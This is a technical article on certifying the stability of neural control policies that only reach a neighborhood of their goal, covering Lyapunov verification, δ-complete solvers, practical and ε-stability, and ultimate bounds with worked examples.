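# Stability guarantees for neural policies that reach only a neighborhood of the goal

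## Why a policy that reaches the goal region can fail a stability proof

A stability proof shows that a controlled system, started anywhere in some region, stays near a chosen operating point and returns to it. Engineers want such proofs for anything that must hold a position or speed despite small disturbances, such as an aircraft or a two-wheeled balancing robot. They usually use a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that decreases as the system moves. The theory of these functions is more than a century old (see the survey *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022).

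Reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The resulting network may swing up a pendulum or fly a quadrotor even though no one has proved anything about its behavior. Often it brings the system close to the goal and keeps it there, but a proof of convergence to the exact goal fails. The proof can fail because the system does not converge, or because the system does converge but the software that checks the proof cannot confirm it. The software may give the same warning in both cases, but the original proof can be completed only if the system converges.

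### The closed loop and what stability means

The state of the system is x (for a pendulum, an angle and an angular velocity), and the action is u. A policy π is a function from states to actions, here a trained neural network whose weights stay fixed during verification. Setting u = π(x) gives the closed loop, in which the current state alone determines all later states. Time can be continuous, with ẋ denoting the rate of change of the state, or discrete, with x⁺ denoting the next state.

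| | Continuous time | Discrete time |
|---|---|---|
| System | ẋ = f(x, u) | x⁺ = F(x, u) |
| Closed loop | ẋ = f(x, π(x)) | x⁺ = F(x, π(x)) |
| Equilibrium x̄ | f(x̄, π(x̄)) = 0 | F(x̄, π(x̄)) = x̄ |
| Change of a function V along the motion | ∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)) | V(F(x, π(x))) − V(x) |

Verification has to cover the closed loop as well as the network. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) explains that a policy can be robust at every step and still end in a violation, because its errors compound over a long run. Proving that a given policy stabilises the system is also stricter than proving that the system can be stabilised. *LLM2Cert* (2026), which uses language models to propose stability proofs, separates the claim that a suitable action exists at each state (∀x ∃u) from the claim that a fixed policy's action π(x) is suitable.

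An equilibrium is a state at which the closed loop stands still. A shift of coordinates puts the goal at the origin, and much of the literature then assumes that the goal is an equilibrium. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, for example, require π(0) = 0 and F(0, 0) = 0 before they begin. Standing still at the goal says nothing about what happens beside it, and three further definitions deal with that:

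- The origin is *stable* if for every ε > 0 there is an η > 0 such that ‖x(0)‖ < η implies ‖x(t)‖ < ε for all t ≥ 0.
- It is *attractive* if there is an η > 0 such that ‖x(0)‖ < η implies x(t) → 0 as t → ∞.
- It is *asymptotically stable* if it is both stable and attractive.

*Deductive Stability Proofs for Ordinary Differential Equations* (Tan and Platzer, 2020) illustrates stability and attraction with a pendulum. A pendulum hanging at rest with friction is asymptotically stable because a light push causes only a small swing, which dies out. Without friction, the pendulum keeps swinging near its resting position, so that position is stable but not attractive. The upright position is also an equilibrium, but it is unstable because the slightest disturbance makes the pendulum fall. Attraction does not imply stability either, since all trajectories may eventually return to the goal even if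 some that start arbitrarily close to it first move far away.

The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which x(t) → 0. Computing it exactly is usually infeasible, so a proof instead shows that some smaller set lies within it.

### Lyapunov functions and their sublevel sets

A certificate is a real-valued function of the state whose inequalities, once checked, imply a property of every trajectory. A Lyapunov function is the certificate for asymptotic stability. In discrete time its conditions are

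V(0) = 0,

V(x) > 0 for x ≠ 0,

V(F(x, π(x))) − V(x) < 0 for x ≠ 0.

In continuous time the last line becomes ∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)) < 0. The method's main advantage is that it doesn't require solving for the trajectories, because the inequalities involve only the current state and one step, or one instant, of motion.

Bof, Carli and Schenato (2018) prove in *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* that these conditions suffice when V is continuous and the closed loop is locally Lipschitz, meaning that the distance between two nearby states grows by at most a constant factor in one step. The proof starts with a ball of radius ε around the origin and takes a sublevel set Ω = {x : V(x) ≤ β} inside it, with β small enough that one step from Ω cannot leave the ball. Since the next state stays in the ball and V does not increase, that state is also in Ω, and so is every later one. Since V is continuous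 and zero at the origin, Ω contains a smaller ball around the origin, and trajectories that start there stay within ε of the origin, which is the definition of stability. The only condition this proof places on the change in V is V(F(x, π(x))) − V(x) ≤ 0.

Convergence requires V to decrease strictly at every state other than the origin. Along a trajectory, V decreases but cannot go below zero, so it approaches some limit c. If c were positive, the trajectory would stay in a closed ring that excludes the origin. The decrease in V is continuous and strictly positive on that ring, so it has a smallest value γ > 0. V would then drop by at least γ at every step and eventually fall below c, which is a contradiction, so c must be zero.

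A set S is invariant if no trajectory leaves it once inside; in discrete time, this means that x ∈ S implies F(x, π(x)) ∈ S. The argument above shows that sublevel sets of a Lyapunov function are invariant, and this is how one obtains a usable region of attraction. Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023), in *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models*, state that if a set of starting states lies inside a sublevel set, and the Lyapunov conditions hold on the whole of that sublevel set, then every trajectory from those states converges. The sublevel set must also stay away from the boundary of the region where the inequalities have been checked, or a trajectory could leave that region. In discrete time, a single step can jump across the boundary, so one also checks that the next state lies inside the region.

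### What a verifier does

These inequalities range over infinitely many states, and no number of test points settles them. A verifier is a program that proves an inequality over a whole region D or returns a possible violation. It usually works on the negation, searching for a state x in D, other than the goal, with

V(x) ≤ 0 or V(F(x, π(x))) − V(x) ≥ 0.

If no such state exists, V is a Lyapunov function on D.

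Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers take a formula over real variables and search for values that make it true. Edwards and colleagues illustrate this with a small network, N(x) = tanh(2 − 2x) − 3 tanh(1 − x) + 3/2. If the query is to find an x ≥ 0 with N(x) < 0, a solver returns "unsat" (unsatisfiable). These solvers are sound, meaning they never return "unsat" when a solution exists, so the result proves that N(x) ≥ 0 for every x ≥ 0.

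Mixed-integer programming suits networks of ReLU units, each of which outputs max(0, z) for an input z. A yes-or-no variable for each unit records whether it is on, and fixing all of these variables makes the network a linear function. If the system and V are also piecewise linear, the solver can maximise the change in V over the region, and the decrease condition holds if the maximum is below zero. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses this method. Even a quadratic term in V complicates the problem, because it makes the objective quadratic and generally nonconvex.

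Bound propagation takes a box of states and computes, layer by layer, a lower and an upper limit on each unit's output. If the upper limit on the change in V is negative, the decrease condition holds on the entire box. If not, the program can split the box into pieces and try again. The verifier α,β-CROWN works this way, and *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) extends it to the products of gradients and dynamics that continuous time requires.

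All of these methods have trouble at the goal, which is the origin. The state does not move there, so the change in V is exactly zero, and a strict inequality on that change cannot hold on any box that contains the origin. Splitting the box does not help, because one of the pieces still contains the origin. A written proof can exclude the origin by adding "for x ≠ 0", but a program that computes with limits and tolerances cannot.

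### What a δ-complete solver may return

The difficulty is easiest to see in SMT solvers built for nonlinear functions. Once a formula contains a sine, the exact problem is undecidable: no algorithm can solve every instance of it. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, therefore ask for slightly less. The user chooses a positive number δ. The solver then forms a δ-weakened version of the formula, in which an equation h(x) = 0 becomes |h(x)| ≤ δ and a condition h(x) ≥ 0 becomes, in effect, h(x) ≥ −δ. A δ-complete solver returns one of two results:

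- "unsat", which means that the original formula has no solution;
- "δ-sat", which means that the weakened formula has one.

This problem is decidable for a very wide class of functions when the variables are confined to bounded intervals. An "unsat" result still proves that the original formula has no solution. A "δ-sat" result is ambiguous, because the original formula may have a solution or may only come within δ of having one. In the second case both results are correct, and the definition allows the solver to return either.

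The loop x⁺ = 0.8x converges to zero, and with V(x) = x², the change in V at each step is 0.64x² − x² = −0.36x². The solver searches the interval from r to 1 for a violation, meaning an x with −0.36x² ≥ 0. None exists for any r > 0, but the weakened condition, −0.36x² ≥ −δ, holds for every x up to √δ/0.6, which is about 0.053 when δ = 0.001. If r is larger than this bound, the solver must return "unsat" and the proof is complete. If r is smaller, the solver may return "δ-sat" even though no violation exists. Reducing δ by a factor of 100 makes the bound 10 times smaller, but it stays above zero for any δ > 0.

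Gao and colleagues argue that the ambiguity of "δ-sat" is acceptable in practice because a system that a tiny perturbation would make unsafe can hardly count as safe. This argument is persuasive for most safety questions, but not for the Lyapunov decrease condition near the goal. That condition always comes within δ of failing there, however fast the system converges, so a "δ-sat" result there gives no information about robustness.

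### Two different reasons for claiming less

The loop x⁺ = 0.8x shows that a verifier can be unable to settle a true claim, and the literature reports the same problem on real examples. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) reports that V and its derivative are so small near the origin that numerical artifacts can give them the wrong sign. *Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2026) removes a small ball around the equilibrium from the check to avoid arithmetic underflow, in which a computer rounds a tiny number to zero. The decrease condition is not required inside this excluded ball. Li and colleagues meet a related problem in the candidate certificate itself. Their V is the output of a sigmoid and nothing forces it to be zero at the goal, so small violations near the goal are unavoidable.

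A small uniform tolerance does not repair the argument either. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (Liu, 2026) treats Lyapunov functions as solutions of the equation ∇V(x) · f(x) = −ω(x), where ω is a chosen function that is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere. An approximate solution leaves a residual, the amount by which it misses the equation. For the stable system ẋ = −x, Liu constructs a residual that stays below any prescribed constant but has an infinite total along a trajectory, so it gives no finite bound on the error in V. A residual of at most a fixed fraction of ω(x) is sufficient, but this requires the residual to shrink to zero at the goal.

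When the closed loop does converge to the goal, a proof by hand can cover the region near the goal where the solver fails. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) calls this difficulty a "vanishing margin" and splits the region in two. Close to the origin, the leading term of the dynamics outweighs the remainder, so an estimate by hand proves that the Lyapunov function strictly decreases. A solver checks the shell outside. Together, the two parts prove convergence to the exact goal from everywhere in the sublevel set.

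No such repair exists for a policy that does not converge to the goal, and trained policies fail to converge in several ways. The state can settle at an offset from the goal, and *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems* (2022) lists such steady-state errors as an open problem of reinforcement-learning control. The state can also end in a limit cycle, repeating a closed orbit around the goal forever. A policy can also chatter, which means it switches rapidly between extreme actions. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (2021) uses "chattering" for solutions that may have to switch infinitely often in a finite time to reach the desired state.

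The orbit can also be irregular. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examined policies trained with three standard methods on simulated control tasks and found trajectories that circle chaotically inside a region of high reward. Two runs that began 0.0001 apart drifted far from each other.

Long and colleagues also note that such policies often converge to a neighborhood of the origin instead of the origin itself. In hardware, this behaviour increases power consumption. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) reports that training a quadrotor's controller to act more smoothly cut its power consumption by almost 80%.

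### A policy that converges everywhere except at the goal

One small system shows genuine non-convergence with arithmetic that fits on a page. The state is a single number and the system, or plant, is

x⁺ = 1.2x + u.

Left alone it drifts away from zero by 20% a step. The policy is a ReLU network that is odd, meaning π(−x) = −π(x), and for x ≥ 0 it computes

π(x) = 6.8x − 14.4 max(0, x − 0.05) + 7.2 max(0, x − 0.1).

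Its slope is therefore 6.8 up to 0.05, then −7.6 up to 0.1, and −0.4 from there on. Add the plant's own 1.2x and the closed loop x⁺ = g(x) is

- g(x) = 8x for 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.05,
- g(x) = 0.4 − 6.4(x − 0.05) for 0.05 ≤ x ≤ 0.1,
- g(x) = 0.8x for x ≥ 0.1,

with g(−x) = −g(x). The weights are a hand-made choice for easy arithmetic; no training run produced them. The kind of defect is plausible all the same. Under a penalty of x² per step, an error of 0.2 costs 0.04 where an error of 1 costs 1, so the reward gives a training program little reason to care about what happens this close to the goal.

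Seen from a distance the policy is excellent. Outside radius 0.1 the distance to the goal shrinks by exactly 20% a step, and a start at x = 1 takes eleven steps to get inside that radius. A start at x = 0.05, much closer to the goal, goes like this:

0.05 → 0.4 → 0.32 → 0.256 → 0.205 → 0.164 → 0.131 → 0.105 → 0.084 → 0.183 → 0.147 → 0.117 → 0.094 → 0.120 → 0.096 → 0.106 → 0.085 → 0.177 → …

The first step moves the state to eight times its initial distance from the goal. The state then moves back in, but whenever it drops below 0.1, the steep middle piece of g pushes it out again.

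The state does not settle into a repeating cycle. The loop has two more equilibria, at about ±0.097, but the slope there is −6.4, so they repel too. In the long run, every circuit passes once through the interval from 0.08 to 0.1, where g stretches small differences by a factor of 6.4, and at most four contracting steps follow before the next pass. The gap between two neighbouring trajectories therefore grows by a factor of at least 6.4 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 2.6 per circuit, so no cycle can attract nearby trajectories. This one-dimensional example shows the same sort of irregular motion found in trained policies.

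The origin is an equilibrium, since g(0) = 0, but it is unstable. Any nonzero state of size less than 0.05 grows eightfold at each step until its size is at least 0.05. It never gets smaller than 0.05 again, because g maps every state of size 0.05 or more to a state of size 0.08 or more. The goal's region of attraction is therefore the goal alone.

It follows that no Lyapunov function exists. Suppose V were one. A trajectory starting at 0.05/8ᵏ reaches exactly 0.05 after k steps, and V does not rise on the way, so V(0.05) ≤ V(0.05/8ᵏ). As k grows, the starting point tends to the origin, and by continuity the right-hand side tends to V(0) = 0. Hence V(0.05) ≤ 0, which contradicts V(x) > 0. The argument uses only that V does not rise, so no V can satisfy even the non-strict condition for plain stability. A larger certificate network, a better solver or a longer search would not help.

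The proof fails because of this fixed policy, not the plant. The action u = −1.2x takes any state to the goal in one step, so for every state x there is an action u that satisfies the decrease condition with V(x) = x².

The policy −0.4x, by contrast, gives the convergent loop x⁺ = 0.8x. Outside radius 0.1, the two loops are identical. With V(x) = |x| and an excluded ball of radius 0.1, a verifier therefore checks the same inequality on the same states and proves it for both loops, though only the second converges to the goal. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* warns that a check with an excluded ball does not establish asymptotic stability of the origin.

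The loops differ in their slope at the goal, which is 0.8 in one and 8 in the other. For a differentiable closed loop in several dimensions, the eigenvalues of its linear approximation at the goal take the place of the slope. The goal is asymptotically stable if all the eigenvalues have absolute value below 1, and unstable if any has absolute value above 1. This test takes little computation and is worth running before attributing a failed proof to the solver, but it is inconclusive when the largest absolute value is exactly 1.

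The test rules out asymptotic stability for the policy with slope 6.8 at the goal, but its trajectories still reach a neighborhood of the goal from any distance and stay there. What can we claim about such a policy instead, and which inequality must a verifier prove first?

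## Practical stability, or fixing the acceptable deviation in advance

One approach is to decide how far the state may stray from the goal, then prove that it never strays further. LaSalle and Lefschetz proposed this in their 1961 monograph *Stability by Liapunov's Direct Method* and called the property practical stability. Vanualailai, Nakagiri and Soma (2001), in *Practical Stability of Hopfield-type Neural Networks*, quote three things an engineer must settle beforehand: how near the desired state the system has to operate, how large its disturbances will be, and how well its starting state can be controlled.

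It makes sense to start with the acceptable deviation and the expected size of the initial error because engineers often know both, and a classical stability proof uses neither. *Practical Stability and Lyapunov Functions* gives the example of an aircraft that may oscillate around a mathematically unstable path and still perform acceptably. A stable system can also behave unacceptably, because stability covers only sufficiently small initial errors and the real ones may be larger.

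In his 1964 lecture *Applications of Liapunov Stability Theory to Control Systems*, LaSalle suggested that the field should perhaps abandon classical stability for a more practical concept. Part of his reason was that computers had not helped apply Lyapunov's method to any general type of problem. That part is now dated, since programs can search for Lyapunov functions and check them. His other reason still applies. He wanted to know which initial errors and disturbances a finished design could tolerate and still reach its target, and he thought this mattered far more than producing optimal controllers.

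### The definition of 1961

Let the system be ẋ = f(x, t) + p(x, t), where f(0, t) = 0 and p is an unknown disturbance. The engineer chooses a bound p̄ on the disturbance, a closed and bounded set Q of permitted states around the origin, and a set Q₀ of initial states inside Q. The origin is practically stable if, for any start time t₀ and any disturbance with ‖p(x, t)‖ ≤ p̄, every solution that starts in Q₀ stays in Q for all t ≥ t₀.

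The classical definition lets the proof choose the initial ball. Here the engineer supplies both sets, and the claim is either true or false for them. For a fixed policy in discrete time, a verifier can prove it with a certificate W and a number c that satisfy

W(x) ≤ c for every x in Q₀,

W(x) > c for every x outside Q,

W(F(x, π(x)) + p) ≤ c whenever W(x) ≤ c and ‖p‖ ≤ p̄.

The set where W ≤ c is then invariant, so the state never leaves Q. W need not decrease, and it need not be zero at the goal.

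The unstable loop x⁺ = g(x) of the previous section satisfies these conditions. Let Q and Q₀ both be the interval |x| ≤ 0.5, and let a disturbance of up to 0.05 act at each step. On that interval |g(x)| is at most 0.4, so the next state is at most 0.45 from the goal, and W(x) = |x| with c = 0.5 completes the proof. The loop x⁺ = 0.99x converges to the goal from every starting point without disturbances, but it fails the same requirement. A constant push of 0.05 moves the state from zero past 0.5 in eleven steps, and the state then approaches 5. Practical stability therefore neither implies Lyapunov stability nor follows from it.

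Whether the loop x⁺ = g(x) is practically stable depends on the chosen numbers. If the engineer can tolerate a deviation of only 0.3, the loop fails for every ball of initial states, however small, because some trajectory starting in the ball reaches 0.05 and then jumps to 0.4.

### Finite or infinite time

Later authors disagree about how long the state has to stay in Q. *Lyapunov functions: necessary and sufficient conditions for practical stability* defines the property on a fixed interval from t₀ to T, and some writers describe all practical stability of the 1960s as a finite-time notion. But *Practical stability in dynamical systems* (2000), which builds on the 1961 monograph, lets time run from zero to infinity, and Vanualailai and colleagues also require the bound for all t ≥ t₀. The original definition has an infinite horizon. The confusion may come from Weiss and Infante, who, according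 to LaSalle's lecture, developed an idea mentioned in the monograph into a theory of finite-time stability.

The difference matters for a trained policy. With a tolerance of 0.3 and a horizon of ten steps, the loop x⁺ = g(x) meets the finite-time requirement if it starts within 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the goal, because ten eightfold increases in that distance do not take it past 0.3. Trajectories from the same starting points can exceed 0.3 soon afterwards. A claim of practical stability is therefore incomplete without a stated horizon.

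LaSalle also sketched what a finite-time proof would check. The system starts in a set B₀ and must reach a target set B₁ within time T. Suppose that V falls at a rate of at least Φ(V), where Φ is a positive function. Let V₀ be the largest value of V on B₀ and V₁ its smallest value on the boundary of B₁. The journey then takes at most

∫ dv / Φ(v), from V₁ to V₀.

If disturbances can add at most M to the rate of change of V, the denominator becomes Φ(v) − M. With Φ(v) = v, V₀ = 1 and V₁ = 0.01, the bound on the arrival time is 4.6 time units without disturbance and 5.3 with M = 0.005. At M = 0.01 the integral diverges, so this argument gives no bound on the arrival time for a target this small.

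### A walking robot with no single goal

Exact convergence is sometimes not a sensible aim. Disturbances can leave a system without any fixed point, and *Practical stability and attractors of systems with bounded perturbations* uses practical stability for that case. A robot that switches between gaits also has no single state to approach, because each gait has its own equilibrium.

*Reactive Gait Composition with Stability* (2023) analyzes practical stability for a model of a two-legged robot that can walk straight ahead or turn 45° to either side. The state is sampled once per stride. Each gait p has a Lyapunov function V_p whose value after each stride is at most λ < 1 times its previous value while that gait is in use. When the robot switches from p to another gait r, V_r replaces V_p and can be larger at the same state. Outside a small sublevel set around the equilibrium of p, V_r is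 at most μ times V_p, and inside it V_r is at most a constant ω.

Suppose the robot starts with every V_p at most ω and keeps each gait for at least N strides. When it switches, either the state is inside the small set and V_r ≤ ω, or V_r ≤ μλᴺω. The second bound is also at most ω if

N ≥ ln μ / ln(1/λ).

The active gait's function therefore never exceeds ω. The set Q₀ is the intersection of the sets {V_p ≤ ω}, and Q is their union. For the three gaits, λ = 0.12 and μ = 8.08, so the required N is just under 1 and the planner can change gait at every stride. The gait controllers are hand-designed, but the argument uses only the behavior of each closed loop, so it would also apply to fixed neural policies if someone could supply and verify the functions V_p.

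### A decaying bound plus a constant

Control theorists also use "practical" for a property that includes movement toward the goal:

‖x(t)‖ ≤ β(‖x(0)‖, t) + d.

The function β grows with the initial distance and decays to zero over time, while d ≥ 0 is a constant. The inequality gives asymptotic stability when d = 0 and practical asymptotic stability when d > 0. In the second case, the state may keep moving forever within distance d of the goal. The 1961 definition does not require such decay, so a state that stays at the edge of Q satisfies it.

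An inequality on the certificate's rate of change is enough to prove such a bound. Take V(x) = ‖x‖²/2 and suppose that V̇ ≤ −aV + b along every trajectory, with a and b positive. Solving the inequality and taking square roots gives

‖x(t)‖ ≤ e^(−at/2) ‖x(0)‖ + √(2b/a).

Vanualailai and colleagues use this inequality on Hopfield-type networks, in which neurons feed their outputs back to one another. Their example has two neurons and periodic inputs that make the motion chaotic. They obtain a = 1 and b = 5412.5, so trajectories that start within a radius slightly above 104 stay within it. The bound is correct but gives little information about the dynamics. The terms that push the first neuron add up to at most 3 and those that push the second to at most 104, and the bound is exactly √(3² + 104²). A proof of practical stability can therefore be uninformative, and we can tell whether it is useful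 only by comparing d with the real tolerance.

The term "practical stability" can be misleading. *Practical Stability in terms of Two Measures for Set Differential Equations* calls a system practically asymptotically stable if it stays within the permitted bound and also, for every ϵ > 0, comes within ϵ of the goal after some time. This is exact convergence, which the version with d > 0 does not guarantee.

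In some work, d reflects the precision of the proof rather than a defect of the system. *Stability Analysis and Data-driven Verification via Recurrent Lyapunov Functions* (Siegelmann, Paganini and Mallada, 2026) uses trajectory data to certify exponential decay between an outer radius R and an inner radius ε. The number of trajectories needed grows only with log(R/ε), so each halving of ε adds roughly the same number of trajectories, although that number rises steeply with the number of state variables. The guarantee that any norm can serve as the certificate assumes that the system is already exponentially stable. If a policy hovers at some distance from the goal, more trajectories cannot reduce ε below that distance.

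In the *semiglobal* version, the designer can make d as small as desired by tuning the controller. *A Characterization of Semiglobal, Practical, Asymptotic Stability for Gain-Parametrized Systems* (2019) treats controllers with adjustable gains, which are numbers that set how strongly the controller reacts. Someone first names the required radii, and the proof then supplies a range of gains that achieves them. Consider

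ẋ = x³ − kx + w, with |w| ≤ 1,

where k is the gain and w a disturbance. For starts up to distance R and a final distance d, any k > R² + 1/d is enough, because the state then moves toward zero whenever d ≤ |x| ≤ R. Once k is fixed, however, an undisturbed start beyond √k runs off to infinity.

A trained network is like a controller with a fixed k. Its weights determine both the region from which it works and the distance d. A semiglobal theorem about a family of controllers applies to one member only if that member satisfies the theorem's condition on the gains. Retraining might reduce d, but no such theorem guarantees this.

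### Epsilon-stability

In 2019 developers of δ-complete solvers proposed a version of practical stability that a program can check despite numerical error. They changed one quantifier in the classical definition. A system is ε-stable at the origin if for every radius τ ≥ ε there is an η > 0 such that

‖x(0)‖ < η implies ‖x(t)‖ < τ for all t ≥ 0.

Classical stability requires the same for every τ > 0. Tan and Platzer treat ε-stability as an instance of a more general definition of stability.

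An η that works for τ = ε also works for every larger τ, so the definition only requires a ball around the goal such that every trajectory starting in it stays less than ε from the goal. The engineer chooses ε, as in 1961, but the initial ball is chosen in the proof and could be very small. The definition also includes no disturbance.

The certificate is an ε-Lyapunov function. Let D be the region under study and B_r the open ball of radius r around the goal. For a fixed policy in continuous time, V must satisfy three conditions:

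1. Outside the outer ball, V has a positive lower bound: V(x) ≥ α > 0 for all x in D outside B_ε.
2. Inside a strictly smaller ball, V stays below that level: for some ε′ < ε and some positive β < α, V(x) ≤ β for all x in B_ε′.
3. Outside the inner ball, V falls at no less than a fixed rate: for some γ > 0, ∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≤ −γ for all x in D outside B_ε′.

The inner ball B_ε′ is the excluded ball, and the policy may do anything there that the continuous dynamics allow. V may rise inside it and doesn't have to be zero at the goal, so an ε-Lyapunov function is not necessarily a Lyapunov function. A non-strict Lyapunov function, the kind that proves plain stability, is not necessarily an ε-Lyapunov function either. For example, the energy of a frictionless pendulum stays constant, which violates the third condition.

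The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a trajectory starts in the inner ball and reaches the edge of the outer one. Because its path is continuous, it crosses the edge of the inner ball for the last time at some t₁ before first reaching the edge of the outer ball at t₂. V is at most β at t₁ and at least α at t₂, so it must have risen in between. But the trajectory spent that whole time in the shell between the balls, where V falls.

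A state that enters the inner ball therefore never leaves the outer one. It can leave the inner ball, since the level curves of V are rarely circles and the distance to the goal can grow while V falls. But it cannot stay in the shell forever, because V is bounded there and falls at a rate of at least γ, so whenever the state leaves the inner ball, it eventually returns. The argument does not show that it ever settles there. The argument also requires a continuous path. In discrete time, a single step can jump across the shell, so the same rule no longer guarantees that the state stays in the outer ball.

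A one-dimensional closed loop shows the conditions at work:

ẋ = x(0.01 − x²), on the region |x| ≤ 1.

The goal is unstable, and every trajectory that starts elsewhere settles at 0.1 or −0.1. Take V(x) = x², ε = 0.25 and ε′ = 0.2. Then α = 0.0625, β = 0.04, and V falls at a rate of at least 0.0024 wherever |x| ≥ 0.2. So the system is ε-stable for ε = 0.25, although no Lyapunov function exists. For an ε below 0.1, no ε-Lyapunov function exists, because trajectories that start arbitrarily close to the goal end up more than ε away from it.

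### Why the conditions tolerate numerical error

In that example, a δ-complete solver can search for a state with |x| ≥ 0.2 at which V̇ ≥ −0.001. With δ = 0.001, the weakened condition is V̇ ≥ −0.002. No state satisfies that either, so the solver must return "unsat". The decrease condition of an ordinary Lyapunov function never has such a margin near the goal.

The same holds in general. The radius ε′ and the constants α, β and γ are not given in advance, so the proof can choose them with room to spare. If V satisfies the conditions, it still satisfies them after someone tightens every inequality by a small enough δ. Two guarantees follow:

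- *Soundness*: if a δ-complete procedure confirms the conditions, V really is an ε-Lyapunov function and the system is ε-stable.
- *Relative completeness*: if V satisfies the conditions, there is some δ > 0 for which the procedure must confirm them, and every smaller tolerance works too.

The completeness is relative because someone has to supply V. A failed search for V proves nothing about the policy, and the theorem does not specify in advance how small δ must be. But the extra constants do not make the check harder, because a program can estimate the largest V in the inner ball, the smallest V outside the outer ball and the largest V̇ outside the inner ball, and then find ε′ by binary search.

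In tests with the solver dReal, a polynomial of degree six proved ε-stability with ε = 10⁻¹² for the time-reversed Van der Pol system, a standard nonlinear test problem with two state variables. The solver also verified certificates for a pendulum with δ = 10⁻⁵⁰ and for a simplified jet engine model, whose states describe mass flow and pressure rise, with δ = 10⁻²⁰. The tolerances are this small because V behaves roughly like the square of the distance near the goal. At a radius of 10⁻¹², V is on the order of 10⁻²⁴, and the solver has to separate α from β at that scale. The same work introduces ε-barriers, a related condition for proving that the state never leaves a set.

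None of these systems has a neural controller. Nearby trajectories of the time-reversed Van der Pol system do converge to the origin, so ε-stability is needed there only because of a limitation of the solver. A neural policy is unlikely to permit such a small ε even if it converges. In single precision, a network with intermediate values around 1 has rounding errors of roughly 10⁻⁷, which are too large to distinguish states 10⁻¹² apart. If a policy settles one centimeter from its goal, ε must be more than one centimeter whatever the solver's precision. This is because V cannot fall at a state where the system stands still, so the inner ball must contain that state.

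## Ultimate boundedness, a bound that holds after finite time

Practical stability starts with a tolerance that the engineer chooses. Another approach starts with a Lyapunov function that has to decrease only outside a ball around the goal, and derives from it how far from the goal the state can still be once it has settled.

That distance is an ultimate bound. A closed loop is *ultimately bounded* with bound b if there is a c > 0 such that for every a < c there is a time T for which

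‖x(0)‖ ≤ a implies ‖x(t)‖ ≤ b for all t ≥ T.

T may depend on a and b, but the same T must work for every starting state within distance a. Schuster (2024), in *Nonlinear Systems and Control*, illustrates the definition with ẋ = −x + d sin t, which has no equilibrium. For d = 0.1, a trajectory that starts at 1 stays within 0.2 of zero after 2.2 time units, and within 0.11 after 4.5.

Ultimate boundedness is an older idea than neural control. In *Note on the boundedness and the ultimate boundedness of solutions*, Yoshizawa (1955) studied such conditions to prove that certain equations have periodic solutions. Control engineers sometimes accept an ultimate bound deliberately. A controller that switches abruptly can excite vibrations in the plant. Smoothing the switch reduces them, but according to GlobalSpec's extract from *Systems and Control*, the smoothed loop may be only ultimately bounded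 instead of asymptotically stable.

### The continuous-time theorem

The standard theorem comes from Hassan Khalil's textbook *Nonlinear Systems*. It limits V from below and above by comparison functions of class K, which are continuous, strictly increasing and zero at zero. For a fixed policy and an excluded ball of radius μ, suppose that

α₁(‖x‖) ≤ V(x) ≤ α₂(‖x‖) for all x in D,

∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≤ −W(x) for all x in D with ‖x‖ ≥ μ,

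where W is continuous and positive everywhere except at the goal. Choose a radius r such that the ball of radius r lies in D. The excluded ball must be small relative to this domain:

μ < α₂⁻¹(α₁(r)).

Every trajectory that starts within α₂⁻¹(α₁(r)) of the goal then satisfies, from some finite time on,

‖x(t)‖ ≤ α₁⁻¹(α₂(μ)).

The proof uses two levels of V, ℓ = α₂(μ) and c = α₁(r). The excluded ball lies inside the sublevel set {V ≤ ℓ}, and the condition on μ makes ℓ smaller than c. Between the two levels, V falls at a rate of at least some k > 0, so the state reaches {V ≤ ℓ} within time (c − ℓ)/k. *Nonlinear Control Lecture # 10 Time Varying and Perturbed Systems*, a set of slides on the site Sambuz, derives this time limit. The state cannot leave again, because V is still falling at the boundary. A learned V that is not quite zero at the goal also works if ℓ is the largest value of V on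 the ball and the final bound is the largest distance from the goal in {V ≤ ℓ}.

### Why the bound is larger than the ball

If V(x) = x₁² + 4x₂², then ‖x‖² ≤ V(x) ≤ 4‖x‖², so the comparison functions are α₁(s) = s² and α₂(s) = 4s². For μ = 0.1, the largest value of V on the ball of radius μ is α₂(0.1) = 0.04, so the ultimate bound is √0.04 = 0.2. If the inequalities hold out to r = 1, μ must be below 0.5, and the guarantee covers initial states within 0.5 of the goal.

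The bound is twice μ because the level curves of V are ellipses. The smallest such ellipse that contains the ball touches it at (0, ±0.1) and extends to (±0.2, 0). A trajectory can leave the ball near the top and travel outward almost along this ellipse while V falls very little. Suppose the motion outside the ball is

ẋ₁ = 2x₂ − 0.01x₁, ẋ₂ = −x₁/2 − 0.01x₂,

which gives V̇ = −0.02V. A trajectory that leaves the ball near (0, 0.1) is at about (0.197, 0) a quarter turn later. These inequalities therefore cannot yield a bound much below 0.2.

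For V(x) = xᵀPx, the ratio of the bound to μ is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of P divided by the smallest. If the level sets of V are long, thin ellipses, the bound is much larger than μ, so V makes a poor certificate even if the policy is good. The Sambuz slides give the example of a damped oscillator under a push of size at most d, where the excluded radius μ is 3.24d and the bound is 5.98d.

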